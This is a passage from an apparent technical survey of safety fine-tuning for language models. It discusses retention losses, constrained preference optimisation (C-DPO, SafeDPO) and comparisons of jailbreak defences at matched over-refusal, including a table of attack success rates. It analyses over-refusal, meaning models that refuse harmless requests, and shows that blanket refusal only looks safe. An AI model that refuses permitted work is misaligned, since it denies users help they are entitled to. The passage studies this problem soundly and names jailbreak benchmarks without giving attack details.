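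A retention loss trains the model on ordinary conversations alongside the safety data. Liu and colleagues build theirs by self-distillation, meaning that the model learns to reproduce its own earlier answers:

L(retention) = −E[ log π(y | x) ], where x is an ordinary prompt and y is the model's own earlier answer

Because the answers are the model's own, this loss should protect its existing abilities without teaching it another model's style. CAT instead uses conversations from a public dataset, and Xhonneux and colleagues note that such data may shift the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. Retention seems better suited to preserving answer quality than to preventing over-refusal. R2D2 and CAT both trained mostly on harmless conversations, but the resulting models still refused simple commands.

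### Constrained objectives

The remaining remedy is to treat safety as a limit. The model should be as helpful as possible, provided that its average harm stays below a threshold. With a reward r for helpfulness and a cost c for harm, a standard way to solve this is to maximize

r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)

minus the usual KL penalty, where λ is the price of harm. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, combine DPO with an adjustable λ. Their method, C-DPO, uses dual gradient descent, which raises λ while average harm is above the limit and lowers it when harm is below. As *BSO* (2026) explains, C-DPO relabels each preference pair by this combined score.

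Suppose one response has a helpfulness score of 3 and a harm score of 2, and a safer response has scores of 1 and 0. At λ = 0.5, the more harmful response has the higher combined score, 2 to 1. At λ = 2, the safer response does, 1 to −1.

A useful answer to a harmless prompt has no harm, so it scores higher than a refusal at any λ. Over-refusal appears when the cost model wrongly assigns harm to such an answer. If it gives the Linux answer a harm of 2 because of the word "kill", the answer scores −1 at λ = 2, below a refusal's score of 0. A higher λ therefore makes these errors more damaging.

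SafeDPO is simpler and has no penalty weight to adjust. It uses pairs in which each response is labeled safe or unsafe. According to *BSO*, it swaps the two responses whenever the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe. When both are safe, it keeps the original preference. It also adds a margin to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, which *BSO* describes as a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective.

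Refusing a harmless question counts as safe under these labels, so SafeDPO discourages over-refusal only if the dataset includes pairs in which a useful answer is preferred to a needless refusal.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits C-DPO with "explicit safety guarantees". The guarantee concerns average harm, so a model can satisfy it and still fail badly on rare jailbreaks. To deal with over-refusal directly, a developer could add a limit on how often the model refuses harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks.

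### Comparing defences at equal over-refusal

Making an undefended model refuse a random share of all requests lowers its attack success rate and its compliance with harmless requests by the same proportion on a fixed set of prompts, although the model has learned nothing about harm. A useful defence has to reduce attack success by a larger proportion than it reduces compliance with harmless requests.

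The table applies this test to Paulus and colleagues' Llama results on WildJailbreak. The last column shows the attack success rate the original model would have if it refused at random just often enough to match the trained model's compliance.

| Training | Compliance on harmless prompts | Attack success | Attack success with random refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 58.6 | – |
| Self-RedTeam | 72.8 | 11.5 | 43.2 |
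| AdvGame, DPO | 69.9 | 6.4 | 41.5 |
| AdvGame, IPO | 78.8 | 6.3 | 46.7 |
| AdvGame, GRPO | 45.6 | 1.5 | 27.0 |

All four trained models do far better than random refusal, so they have learned something about which prompts are harmful. The IPO version has the same attack success rate as the DPO version and its compliance is nine points higher, so it looks like the better defence on those two measures. But it also gave harmful answers to 10.9% of HarmBench's plain requests, compared with 3.1% for DPO.

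The GRPO version is the safest on this test but complies with fewer than half of the harmless prompts. If the DPO version refused prompts at random often enough to match GRPO's compliance rate on harmless prompts, its attack success rate would fall to 4.2%, which is still above GRPO's 1.5%. Over-refusal therefore doesn't explain all of GRPO's advantage on these prompts. This adjustment wouldn't work for attacks such as PAIR, which can try again after a random refusal.

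LifelongSA shows that a low attack success rate can be misleading on its own. Its attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 0.1%, but it complied with only 11.2% of the harmless prompts and scored 4.4 on Arena-Hard, compared with 41.0 for AdvGame.

A better comparison would train each method at several settings, such as different values of β or different shares of benign pairs, and compare versions with equal compliance. The choice of compliance test can still change the result. On WildJailbreak, the model trained with latent attacks complied with 68.0% of harmless prompts and had an attack success rate of 5.75%, close to AdvGame's 69.9% and 6.4%. The latent-attack model was also far better against DAN prompts. On XSTest, however, it complied with only 62.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 88.0% for AdvGame. Matching the models on WildJailbreak would therefore probably favor latent attacks,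 but matching them on XSTest would require making the latent-attack model much less cautious, which could reduce its robustness.
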